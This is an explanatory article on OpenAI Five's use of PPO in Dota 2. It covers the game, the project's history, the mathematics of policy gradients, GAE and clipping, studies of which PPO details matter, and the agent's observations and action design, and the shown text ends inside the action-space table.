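# OpenAI Five: PPO at scale in Dota 2 and what it shows about policy-gradient methods

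## Dota 2, reinforcement learning and the OpenAI Five project

OpenAI Five was a team of neural networks that played Dota 2, a competitive video game for two teams of five. The AI company OpenAI trained it from June 2018 to April 2019 by having it play against itself. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. The match used a restricted form of the game, with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

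OpenAI trained OpenAI Five with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose method that its own researchers had published in 2017, and used far more computing power than anyone had given PPO before. PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it improves behaviour by making actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. Besides scale, the win depended on hand-designed rewards, a purpose-built training system and ten months of continual engineering. This complicates the use of OpenAI Five as a standard example in arguments about how far a fairly simple method of this kind can go on scale alone.

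### The game

Valve Corporation released Dota 2 in 2013, and over the next six years an average of 500,000 to a million people played it at any one time. Professionals play it full time, and the prize pool of the 2019 world championship exceeded $35 million.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a game played on a square map, with the two teams' bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Every player controls one character, called a hero, with its own set of spells. Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Towers guard the lanes, and a constant stream of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walks along them, attacking any enemies they meet.

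Heroes start weak. They earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, spend the gold on items, and use the experience to improve their spells. A hero who struggles to kill one creep in the opening minutes can often kill a crowd of them at once by the end. A hero who dies is out of play for a while and earns little, so small leads tend to compound. Much of the strategy lies in deciding when to stop collecting gold and attack a tower as a team, since nobody gets richer during the attack.

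Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, and fog of war covers the rest of the map. An enemy hero who disappears from a lane may have returned to base to heal or may be waiting in the trees with four teammates.

Before the game starts, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a draft. Some heroes combine well and some counter others, so a team can lose most of its chance of winning in the draft. In August 2018, a live audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI (2018), the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the first move, and it lost.

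### Why it looked hard to learn

A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which comes to roughly 20,000 decisions a game. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. The comparison somewhat overstates Dota's relative complexity, because almost every move in Go has strategic weight, while most single actions in Dota, such as a step to the left, hardly matter, as OpenAI (2018) acknowledged when it announced the system. But having so many minor actions also makes learning hard, because a team that wins has to work out which few of its 20,000 decisions won the game, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

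Hidden information adds to the difficulty. Unlike chess and Go players, who see the whole board, a Dota player has to infer what the opposing team is doing from where its heroes were last visible. Two situations that look the same on screen can call for opposite responses.

Dota 2 also offers many possible actions at each decision. In the two games against OG, the average ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero, compared with around 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go. Berner and colleagues counted every combination of an action, its target, its position on a small grid and its timing to the frame, so the same spell aimed at two neighbouring spots counts twice. The number of meaningfully different choices is much smaller, but a system that begins by acting at random still has a very large space to search for useful behaviour.

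Speed was a more practical obstacle. Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and advancing the game by one frame takes milliseconds, while a chess or Go program needs nanoseconds. Any method that learns from vast numbers of games incurs this delay on every frame. Valve also updated the game about once every two weeks, so the rules changed while the system was learning them.

### Reinforcement learning, from a single creep

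Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. OpenAI (2019) describes deep reinforcement learning as training a neural network "to achieve goals using rewards and punishments".

Suppose a hero stands a few steps from a nearly dead enemy creep, with fog beyond it. The hero can step forward and strike, or hold back. The **policy** is the function that turns the hero's observations into a probability for each action; here it currently gives each option 50%. The **reward** is the number the hero receives afterwards. In OpenAI's scheme, finishing off a creep gave about 0.4 in total and dying gave −1. Suppose also that stepping forward always gets the creep, but one time in four an enemy in the fog then kills the hero. Stepping forward is then worth 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 on average, and holding back is worth 0.

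The **value function** predicts the reward still to come. For a hero that steps forward half the time, the right prediction here is 0.075. The difference between the actual result and this prediction is called the advantage. If the hero steps forward and survives, it collects 0.4, which is 0.325 more than predicted, and a policy-gradient method makes stepping forward a little more likely in similar situations. If the hero dies, the total is −0.6, which is 0.675 less than predicted, and the method makes stepping forward less likely. A single try can mislead badly, since the better choice ends in death one time in four. Averaged over many tries, the advantage of stepping forward is +0.075, so the policy gradually shifts toward stepping forward. The need to average over many tries is a large part of why such methods require so much data.

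A full game from start to finish is an **episode**, and rewards arrive all through it. The **discount factor**, written γ and slightly below 1, sets how much later rewards count now. The quantity to maximise from time step *t* onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where each *r* is the reward at one time step. Tiny changes in γ matter a great deal when there are 7.5 steps a second. During one early training run OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At the lower setting a reward loses half its weight for every 46 seconds of delay, so a tower that will fall in five minutes counts for about 1% of its worth. At the higher setting it counts for about half. A system with the lower setting has almost no incentive to give up gold now for a tower later.

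In **self-play**, the learning system plays against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and no human games are needed. In OpenAI Five's first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training they were fighting over lanes and collecting gold, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

The last distinction is between **on-policy** data, which comes from the policy now being updated, and **off-policy** data, which comes from a different policy, such as last week's version. Old data misleads because the result of an action depends on what the player does next. Suppose last week's hero often died because it stepped forward, killed the creep and then stayed in the fog. This week's hero may have learned to retreat at once, which makes stepping forward a better idea than it was in the old games. PPO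 is designed for data that is on-policy or close to it. Collecting strictly on-policy data is slow in Dota because a training game could take up to two hours, so a system that waited for each game to finish under the latest policy could make only one update in that time.

### From one hero to five

OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly for convenience. In *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a Y Combinator podcast interview, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman recalled going down the list of the most popular games on the streaming site Twitch in November 2016. League of Legends came first, but unlike Dota 2, it did not run on Linux and had no programming interface. An engineer, Rafał Józefowicz, then spent about three months writing a rule-based bot by hand. A colleague built a reinforcement-learning bot in a week or two, and it beat the handwritten one.

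The team first worked on the one-on-one version of the game. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a tester from near the bottom of the player rankings was still improving faster than the bot in early May 2017. By 7 August the bot was beating professionals, and on 11 August it beat Dendi, a former world champion, on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), stressed that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitating human players or using tree search (looking ahead through possible moves, as chess programs do). Brockman's later account differs slightly. Brockman had trained a network to copy one opening manoeuvre from human replays, in which a hero obstructs its own creeps to slow them down, and a colleague then refined the network with reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether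 this was the network used on stage.

OpenAI's real goal was five-against-five play, and it first planned to use more imitation learning to get there. By August 2017 it had collected 5.8 million expert games for this purpose. The eventual system learned from self-play instead, and OpenAI used human games only to vary the items that heroes bought in training.

OpenAI announced the five-player system on 25 June 2018, when it had begun to beat amateur teams. On 5 August it won a best-of-three against a team of mostly former professionals. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a team of Chinese stars. In *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI proposed training the system further, fixing more bugs and removing the remaining hand-scripted logic.

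Training continued through the winter, and OpenAI Five beat OG in April. Two days later OpenAI announced that it was retiring the system from competition. The public could play against it from 18 to 21 April, and OpenAI switched it off on the 22nd. The full technical account, *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning*, appeared on 13 December 2019. The copy credited to Berner and colleagues and dated 2021 is the same paper.

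### What OpenAI expected, and what it concluded

When the project started, published systems mostly learned over much shorter time spans. In the paper that introduced PPO, the longest time horizon gave a reward half a second away half the weight of an immediate one. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that long games would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. In a hierarchical system, one level picks goals that last for minutes, such as taking the middle tower, and a lower level chooses the moves to reach them. The upper level then makes perhaps dozens of choices in a game, which makes credit assignment far easier.

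OpenAI Five had no higher level of control above the networks that played the heroes. Apart from some scripted tasks such as buying items, each hero's network chose its action at every step of the game. After the win over OG, OpenAI said it had been surprised to find that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Berner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, naming larger batches of data and longer training as the key factors.

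This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own project, and there are reasons to treat it cautiously. One is that the surprise came early, and the team was relying on scale well before it had evidence from the full game. In the November 2017 interview, months before the five-player system appeared, the research scientist Szymon Sidor said that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve, and that the machine-learning science itself had taken perhaps a few person-weeks. Brockman gave a similar account in court in 2026, as reported in The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*. He said that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the number every week, and that the gains never tapered off. These accounts don't contradict the original expectation, since the team could have found scaling productive and still expected it to stop working at some point.

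OpenAI attributed the difference between the defeats of August 2018 and the win of April 2019 to eight times more training compute, but over the same months it also doubled the size of the network's memory layer, gave the network new information about the game and let it control decisions that scripts had made before. OpenAI's 2018 statement had said that existing algorithms worked at sufficient scale and "with a reasonable way of exploring", which in practice included a good deal of human design. Its later statement left out the condition about exploration.

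OpenAI also did not report training a hierarchical system at the same scale for comparison. Berner and colleagues say they considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early on, and that PPO was the first to show any progress. That is a sensible reason to choose PPO, but it doesn't show how much better PPO was than the alternatives. At most, the win over OG shows that new methods were unnecessary for this game under these rules. By OpenAI's count, the version that beat OG had played about 45,000 years of Dota. A better algorithm might have reached the same level with much less play, and OpenAI named reducing the amount of experience as a next challenge for the field.

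## What PPO computes and what its theory promises

PPO builds on a much older method for updating a network from the results of play. Each of its additions addresses a weakness in that method, so PPO is easiest to follow in the order those weaknesses appear.

### The basic gradient and why it is noisy

A policy with parameters θ gives action *a* the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ in situation *s*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from this estimate of how to change θ:

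$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The formula averages over a batch of *N* recorded decisions. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ scales that gradient and determines its sign. The gradient of the logarithm equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so a rare action gets more weight each time it appears, which corrects for its low frequency in the data.

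The simplest version uses the total later reward, $G_t$, in place of the advantage. Its updates point in the right direction on average but are very noisy. In the earlier example, the hero beside the nearly dead creep might be on a winning team and due to collect another 10 points of reward whatever it does now. Holding back then earns 10, and stepping forward earns 10.4 if the hero survives and 9.4 if it dies. All three numbers are positive, so the method makes whichever action the hero tried more likely, even when it was fatal. The method learns to prefer stepping forward only from the small differences between these large updates, which takes a great many tries.

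Subtracting a baseline removes most of this. If the value function predicts 10.075, the three results become −0.075, +0.325 and −0.675, the same advantages as before. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline *b* doesn't depend on the action, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=0$$

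There is still a lot of noise in Dota, because the reward a hero receives over the next few minutes depends on its own later actions, its four teammates and its five opponents, and hardly at all on the step it has just taken.

### Generalized Advantage Estimation

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) reduces the remaining noise by using the value function's predictions in place of part of the future. It starts from the surprise at each time step, which is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction:

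$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The advantage is then a fading sum of surprises, up to the end of the recorded stretch of play:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Suppose the value function predicts 2.0. The hero moves, earns nothing, and the prediction rises to 2.3. One time step later an enemy appears and the prediction falls to 1.9. Nothing surprising happens after that. If we ignore γ, which is almost 1, the surprises are +0.3 and −0.4. With λ at 0, the move gets an advantage of +0.3, since only the first surprise counts. With λ at 1 it gets −0.1, and with λ at 0.95 it gets −0.08.

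Changing the discount factor γ changes the goal itself, while changing λ only alters how far the estimate relies on the value function. A low λ gives steady estimates that carry over every error in the value function's predictions. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel out, leaving mostly actual reward, so the estimate is more accurate on average but much noisier. OpenAI kept λ at 0.95 throughout. At that setting a surprise loses half its weight in about 13 time steps, or under two seconds of play, so credit for slower plans had to reach an action mainly through the value function.

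### The probability ratio and clipping

The estimate $\hat g$ requires on-policy data, so a second update from the same games is not justified in the same way as the first. Schulman and colleagues write that, in practice, repeated updates of this kind often cause "destructively large policy updates". Discarding every batch after one small step would be safe but would waste data.

The remedy starts with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the recorded action:

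$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The method maximises the average of $\rho_t\hat A_t$, called the surrogate objective, instead of following $\hat g$ directly. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose an action, each recorded instance of that action counts double. Before the first update, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of the surrogate is exactly $\hat g$. Without a limit on the ratios, however, the optimiser would keep raising the ratio of any action that happened to turn out well.

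PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), maximises the same surrogate while capping the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Enforcing the cap takes an expensive calculation at every update. PPO changes the objective instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

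The symbol $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ again means an average over the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε with its nearer end. OpenAI Five used ε = 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2.

Consider an action with an old probability of 0.10:

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of a further update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
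| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

When the advantage is positive, the objective increases as the action's probability rises to 0.12, then stays flat. When the advantage is negative, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.08, then stays flat.

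The third and fifth rows show why the formula takes a minimum. All actions share the same network, so an update meant for one can shift another's probability the wrong way. In the third row, the probability of a good action has dropped from 0.10 to 0.05. The clipped term alone would stay at 0.8 and provide no gradient to raise the probability again. The minimum is the unclipped 0.5, which still rises with the probability, so the next update can correct the drop.

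In the second row, by contrast, nothing pulls the probability back from 0.15 toward 0.12. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but updates for other actions can still do so. Clipping also has no effect on the first step from fresh data, when every ratio equals 1, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the optimiser and its learning rate. In their measurements, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping is meant to enforce.

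A Dota action consisted of a main action, such as attacking or casting a spell, plus a delay, a target unit and a map offset, although many actions ignored some of these. If a policy chooses the four parts independently, the probability of the whole action is the product of their probabilities. Raising each by 5% gives a ratio of 1.05⁴, or about 1.22, which is outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range. If instead one part becomes 25% more likely and another 20% less likely, the changes cancel and the ratio is 1. Berner and colleagues don't specify whether OpenAI Five used one ratio for the whole action or a separate one for each part, so the practical meaning of its 0.2 setting is uncertain.

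### The value loss and the entropy bonus

The full objective has two more terms:

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t-c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The first of these trains the value function by penalising the squared gap between its prediction and a target, usually the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In OpenAI Five the policy and the value function shared one large memory layer, so both loss terms updated that layer's parameters, and the weight $c_1$ set the balance between them. OpenAI varied $c_1$ between 0.25 and 1.

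The last term is the entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$S[\pi_\theta](s)=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A small reward for entropy makes the policy less likely to settle on mediocre actions before it has tried the alternatives. OpenAI set the weight on this reward, $c_2$, to 0.01 early in training and later lowered it to 0.001.

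### What trust-region theory guarantees

Keeping updates small has a mathematical justification, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, set out before proposing a replacement for clipping. It begins with an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002. Write η(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. Then for any new policy π̃,

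$$\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\tilde\pi,\;a\sim\tilde\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

In words, the improvement depends on the average advantage, by the old policy's standards, of the actions that the new policy takes in the situations that the new policy reaches. Those situations are the difficulty, because the recorded games contain only the ones that the old policy reached. Using the old situations instead introduces an error, and a later theorem puts a limit on it:

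$$\eta(\tilde\pi)-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar A}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2\gamma\,\xi\,\bar D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy reached. $\bar D$ is the average total variation distance in those situations, meaning the share of probability that the new policy has moved from some actions to others. ξ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any one situation. Whenever the first term is larger than the second, the new policy is certain to be better. A series of such steps would improve the policy every time, which is the promise behind the term "trust region".

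The penalty grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee is very weak for long games. With the 180-second horizon that OpenAI used early in its 2019 rerun, 1/(1 − γ) is 1,350 time steps. The average advantage can't exceed ξ, so the guarantee can hold only if the average total variation distance is below (1 − γ)/2γ, or about 0.0004, which means changing roughly one decision in 2,700. A policy whose ratios were all at the edge of PPO's clipping range would have a distance of 0.1, about 270 times too large. OpenAI's individual updates may have been far smaller, but the clipping setting of 0.2 didn't ensure that.

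TRPO departs from the theorem by using an average KL limit that the user chooses. Clipping departs further because it uses only the probability of the action the hero took. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the hero took the first. An update could leave the first probability at 0.10 while cutting the second to almost zero and doubling the third, and the ratio would still be exactly 1. Xie and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that with three or more actions, the KL divergence can grow without limit while the ratio stays in range. They add that this result concerns a single data point, and that a large batch is less exposed to the problem because it samples the other actions too. OpenAI's batches held a million or more time steps, so this weakness probably mattered less there than in small experiments.

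Some theory does support clipping. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, note that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region but fits a framework called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement for an idealised version of the algorithm that solves each update exactly. They also tested a departure from standard PPO, multiplying each completed update by a constant, in some tasks as large as 2.3. Choosing the constant separately for each task improved results by 5–10% over a heavily tuned PPO on two of three sets of tasks and brought no gain on the third.

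OpenAI Five was trained under conditions far from those that any of these theorems assume. The theorems assume that the policy has access to the complete state of the game, but each Dota team saw only part of the map, and the network had to rely on memory for the rest. Treating the whole history of observations as the state solves this problem in theory, but OpenAI's training passed gradients back through only 16 time steps of memory at a time. The theorems also assume that the data come from the current policy, whereas OpenAI's data came from slightly older versions of it.

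Self-play causes a deeper problem because the guarantee compares two policies in the same environment. In most training games the opponent was the policy itself, so each update also changed the environment. A rock-paper-scissors player that always plays rock against its own copy can improve by switching to paper, but the copy makes the same switch. The next improvement is scissors, and then rock again. Every step satisfies the theorem, yet the player ends up where it began. PPO does not rule out such cycles, so OpenAI Five's steady progress is an experimental result that does not follow from the theory.

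### Which parts of PPO do the work

Theory offers little support for clipping, so the case for it rests on experiments. In the original PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots on seven tasks for a million time steps each, three times per setting, and scaled the scores so that random actions gave 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and penalties on KL divergence scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Using neither scored −0.39, which was negative only because the robot did far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, but a rival algorithm, ACER, had the better final score on 28, against 19 for PPO.

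Engstrom and colleagues suspected that something other than clipping explained PPO's lead over TRPO. They listed nine details that were present in OpenAI's standard code but absent from its TRPO code, including scaled rewards, normalised observations, a special initialisation of the network and a learning rate that falls over time. They then trained both algorithms with and without such details, using at least 80 agents for each average:

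| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, adding the details raised PPO's score by about 370 points and TRPO's by about 420, while switching between the algorithms changed the score by at most 100. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details clearly scored highest. PPO without clipping scored close to ordinary PPO on two tasks but lower on Walker2d.

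This seems to conflict with the −0.39 in the original paper. Tuning probably explains the difference. Schulman and colleagues removed clipping and kept the other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings and ended up with learning rates five to eight times lower than ordinary PPO's. Small enough steps keep a policy close to its predecessor without clipping. OpenAI Five's learning rate was also low, at 0.00005 or less, but the same rate can have quite different effects in networks of such different sizes.

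In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study at Google. They implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks, randomly varying related choices together. They compared options by the 95th percentile of the results, roughly the best result a user would get from trying 20 configurations. PPO's objective performed best on four tasks and close to the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, which the researchers attribute to its inability to handle data collected by earlier versions of the policy.

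The two studies are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues mainly compared two ways of limiting updates and found little difference, while Andrychowicz and colleagues included methods with no such limit and found that they performed worse. Some limit clearly helps when an algorithm makes several passes over the same data, but the evidence that it has to be clipping is much weaker.

Details also mattered a lot in the Google study. Starting the policy's last layer with weights 100 times smaller raised the Humanoid score by 66%. GAE beat a simpler estimator that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and the discount factor was among the most important settings. Separate networks for the policy and the value function did better on four of five tasks. These findings may not carry over to Dota, however. OpenAI Five used one network for both and still became superhuman, and the robots in the Google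 study learned from one or two million time steps in total, about as many as OpenAI Five used in a single batch.

More recent work has tried to replace clipping outright. Xie and colleagues substitute a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1:

$$\rho_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(\rho_t-1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, the new method's objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε. Beyond the peak its gradient lowers the action's probability, whereas the clipped objective has no gradient there. With three-layer networks, PPO scored higher on three of six tasks, but with seven layers the new method scored higher on all six. On one of them, PPO's score fell from 5,323 with three layers to 1,003 with seven, and the average ratio in a batch was at worst 548 away from 1. The researchers kept the other settings unchanged as the networks grew, so a lower learning rate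 might have prevented PPO's decline. OpenAI Five is evidence that PPO can train a large network, since it used PPO to train one with 159 million parameters.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested the same penalty on language models learning to solve mathematics problems. They trained 80 models to compare the penalty with GRPO, a descendant of PPO that keeps the clipping but replaces the value function with comparisons between several answers to the same problem. Training with clipping became unstable when each batch was reused for about eight rounds of updates, and in most configurations it collapsed by 16 rounds. Training with the penalty stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. When fresh data is used for only one update, the two objectives are equivalent, because every ratio is 1 and neither clipping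 nor the penalty has any effect.

When training OpenAI Five, OpenAI aimed to use each sample about once and within about one version of the policy that produced it, because it had found that older or reused data slowed learning. Each version lasted 32 gradient steps, so PPO's probability ratios would have moved away from 1, but perhaps not far. Clipping may have been a safeguard that seldom took effect, but Berner and colleagues don't report how often it did.

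### How OpenAI settled on PPO

Berner and colleagues explain only in a footnote that they chose PPO because it was "the first to show initial learning progress". The alternatives they considered included Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, and evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to the parameters and keep those that score well. The footnote doesn't include scores, the names of the other policy-gradient methods or the amount of tuning each candidate received.

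Performance can depend heavily on details of the code, so an early lead is weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. OpenAI also had unusual experience with PPO, its own method. It had written the standard implementation, and Filip Wolski is an author of both the PPO paper and the Dota paper. Another team with a well-tuned version of a different algorithm might have chosen differently.

OpenAI published no experiments comparing PPO with alternatives for OpenAI Five. Its controlled tests varied the batch size, the age and reuse of data, the planning horizon, the rewards, the entropy bonus and the number of heroes, but always used PPO with clipping at 0.2. Berner and colleagues write that many details, "even some large ones, were set for historical reasons" or after preliminary checks. OpenAI Five also had its own versions of the details that Engstrom and colleagues studied, such as normalised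 observations, scaled rewards and limits on the gradient, and no published test separates their contribution from PPO's. The most useful missing experiment would have been a small run with clipping switched off, the learning rate retuned and equally fresh data. If that agent had learned equally well, the results would be due to policy gradients in general and to the system that kept the data fresh.

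## What the agent saw, did and was rewarded for

PPO improves a policy by trial and error, but people have to decide what the policy can observe, which actions it can choose from and which results are rewarded. OpenAI made all these decisions by hand for OpenAI Five. The decisions removed a good deal of Dota 2 from the learning problem, which affects how much of the result to credit to PPO.

### Observations from the game's interface

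OpenAI Five read the state of the game as data, through a programming interface that Valve provides for bots, rather than from a screen as a human player does. At every time step, each hero's network received about 16,000 values. Berner and colleagues count 14,534 numbers and yes-or-no flags, plus 1,200 categorical values such as the name of a spell or the type of a unit.

Most of these values described units. The input had room for 189 units: five heroes, 30 creeps, 21 buildings, 30 wards (items that players plant on the map to watch an area) and one courier, which carries purchases from the shop to the heroes, for each team, plus 15 neutral creatures. For each unit, the network received its position, the direction it faced, its speed, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 time steps, or about two seconds. The network received much more detail about heroes, including every item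 they carried and the time until each spell was ready again.

The input left out units hidden by the fog of war, except that when an enemy hero disappeared, the network kept receiving the hero's last visible state and the time since it was last seen. The network therefore didn't have to remember where an enemy hero had been, but it still had to infer where the hero might have gone. The input also included some quantities, calculated by code, that a human player has to judge by eye, such as the time until a projectile would land and the number of creeps attacking a given unit.

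Berner and colleagues give two reasons for using data instead of pixels. They wanted to study strategy rather than visual processing, and drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times more computing power. In June 2018 OpenAI estimated that this rendering alone would take thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Using data also meant that the network did not have to recognise objects on a screen or decide where to look. A human has to move the camera and click on units to get information that the network received all at once.

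Gaps in the input affected what the agent learned. Human players can see the areas under fire from a spell called Shrapnel, but the agent's observations didn't include them until shortly before the June 2018 announcement. OpenAI found that the heroes learned to walk out of these areas, because they could detect their health falling, but didn't learn to avoid walking in.

### One network, five copies

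The first part of the network condensed the 16,000 values into a single vector. It converted each categorical value into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Small sub-networks called encoders then processed each spell, item and unit. For example, one encoder processed all the items a hero carried, and the network merged the results by keeping the largest value in each position (max-pooling). The network used the same item and spell encoders for allied and enemy heroes, so what it learned about an item carried by a teammate also applied when an enemy carried it.

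The embeddings came to reflect what things do in the game. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, measured how closely the embeddings of actions that players consider similar pointed in the same direction. At the start of training, the embeddings in these pairs were no more alike than those in any other pair. Their similarity had noticeably increased after about 5,000 steps and levelled off at around 30,000.

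The condensed vector went into a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network layer that carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The LSTM had 4,096 units and held 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. Comparatively small output layers used its state to compute both the action choices and the value function's prediction.

Five copies of this network played the five heroes. They shared parameters, so the experience of all five heroes trained one policy, but each copy kept its own memory. Teammates in Dota share vision, so the copies received almost the same input. To tell them apart, OpenAI gave each copy the embedding of the hero it controlled. A few other inputs differed, including the distance from that hero to every unit, the terrain around the hero and its previous action.

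OpenAI's announcement stressed that the heroes had no explicit communication channel. Irpan (2018), a reinforcement-learning researcher, had expected that each hero would at least need to know its teammates' actions, but then realised that the input already revealed them. If a teammate's position has changed, it has moved. If it has lost mana (the energy that spells use up) and a spell has become unavailable, it has just cast that spell. Irpan found the teamwork less surprising given such rich observations.

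The five copies of the network could also share some information. A diagram that OpenAI (2018) released that August shows them max-pooling a quarter of their processed observations before the memory layer. Each copy's input included its own last action, so the pooling could pass on what every teammate had just done, but it could not directly share what was in their memories. Berner and colleagues added the pooling in case the copies needed one another's distinct inputs, but acknowledge that those inputs may have been unnecessary.

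The agent had no higher level of control, so the LSTM was one of the few places where it could store a plan lasting minutes. Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict future events from the LSTM's state. These networks could often predict, 30 to 90 seconds in advance, which buildings a team would attack. Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence of planning. The LSTM's state clearly held information about the fairly distant future, but that information could have been a good forecast rather than a plan. Predictions of what the enemy team would destroy also improved with training, even though the agent did not plan those attacks.

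### Choosing an action

Most orders in Dota consist of a command and a target. OpenAI Five therefore built each action from several parts:

- a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell, with at most 30 to choose from;
- a delay of zero to three frames;
- a target unit, chosen from the 189 in the input;
- an offset, meaning a point on a 9 × 9 grid around the hero or the target.

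Multiplying these gives 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations. A network that scored every combination would need one output for each. Scoring each part separately, including the two coordinates of the offset, takes only 30 + 4 + 189 + 9 + 9 = 241 outputs, plus some extra ones for special cases.

Different actions used different parts:

| Kind of action | Example | Parts used besides the delay |
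|---|---|---|
| No target | Switching the mode of an item | None |
| Point | Moving | Offset from the hero |
| Unit | Attacking | Target unit |
| Unit and offset | Casting Shrapnel | Target unit and offset from it |
| Teleport | Using a Town Portal Scroll | Teleport target and offset from it |
| Ward | Placing an Observer Ward | Ward offset |

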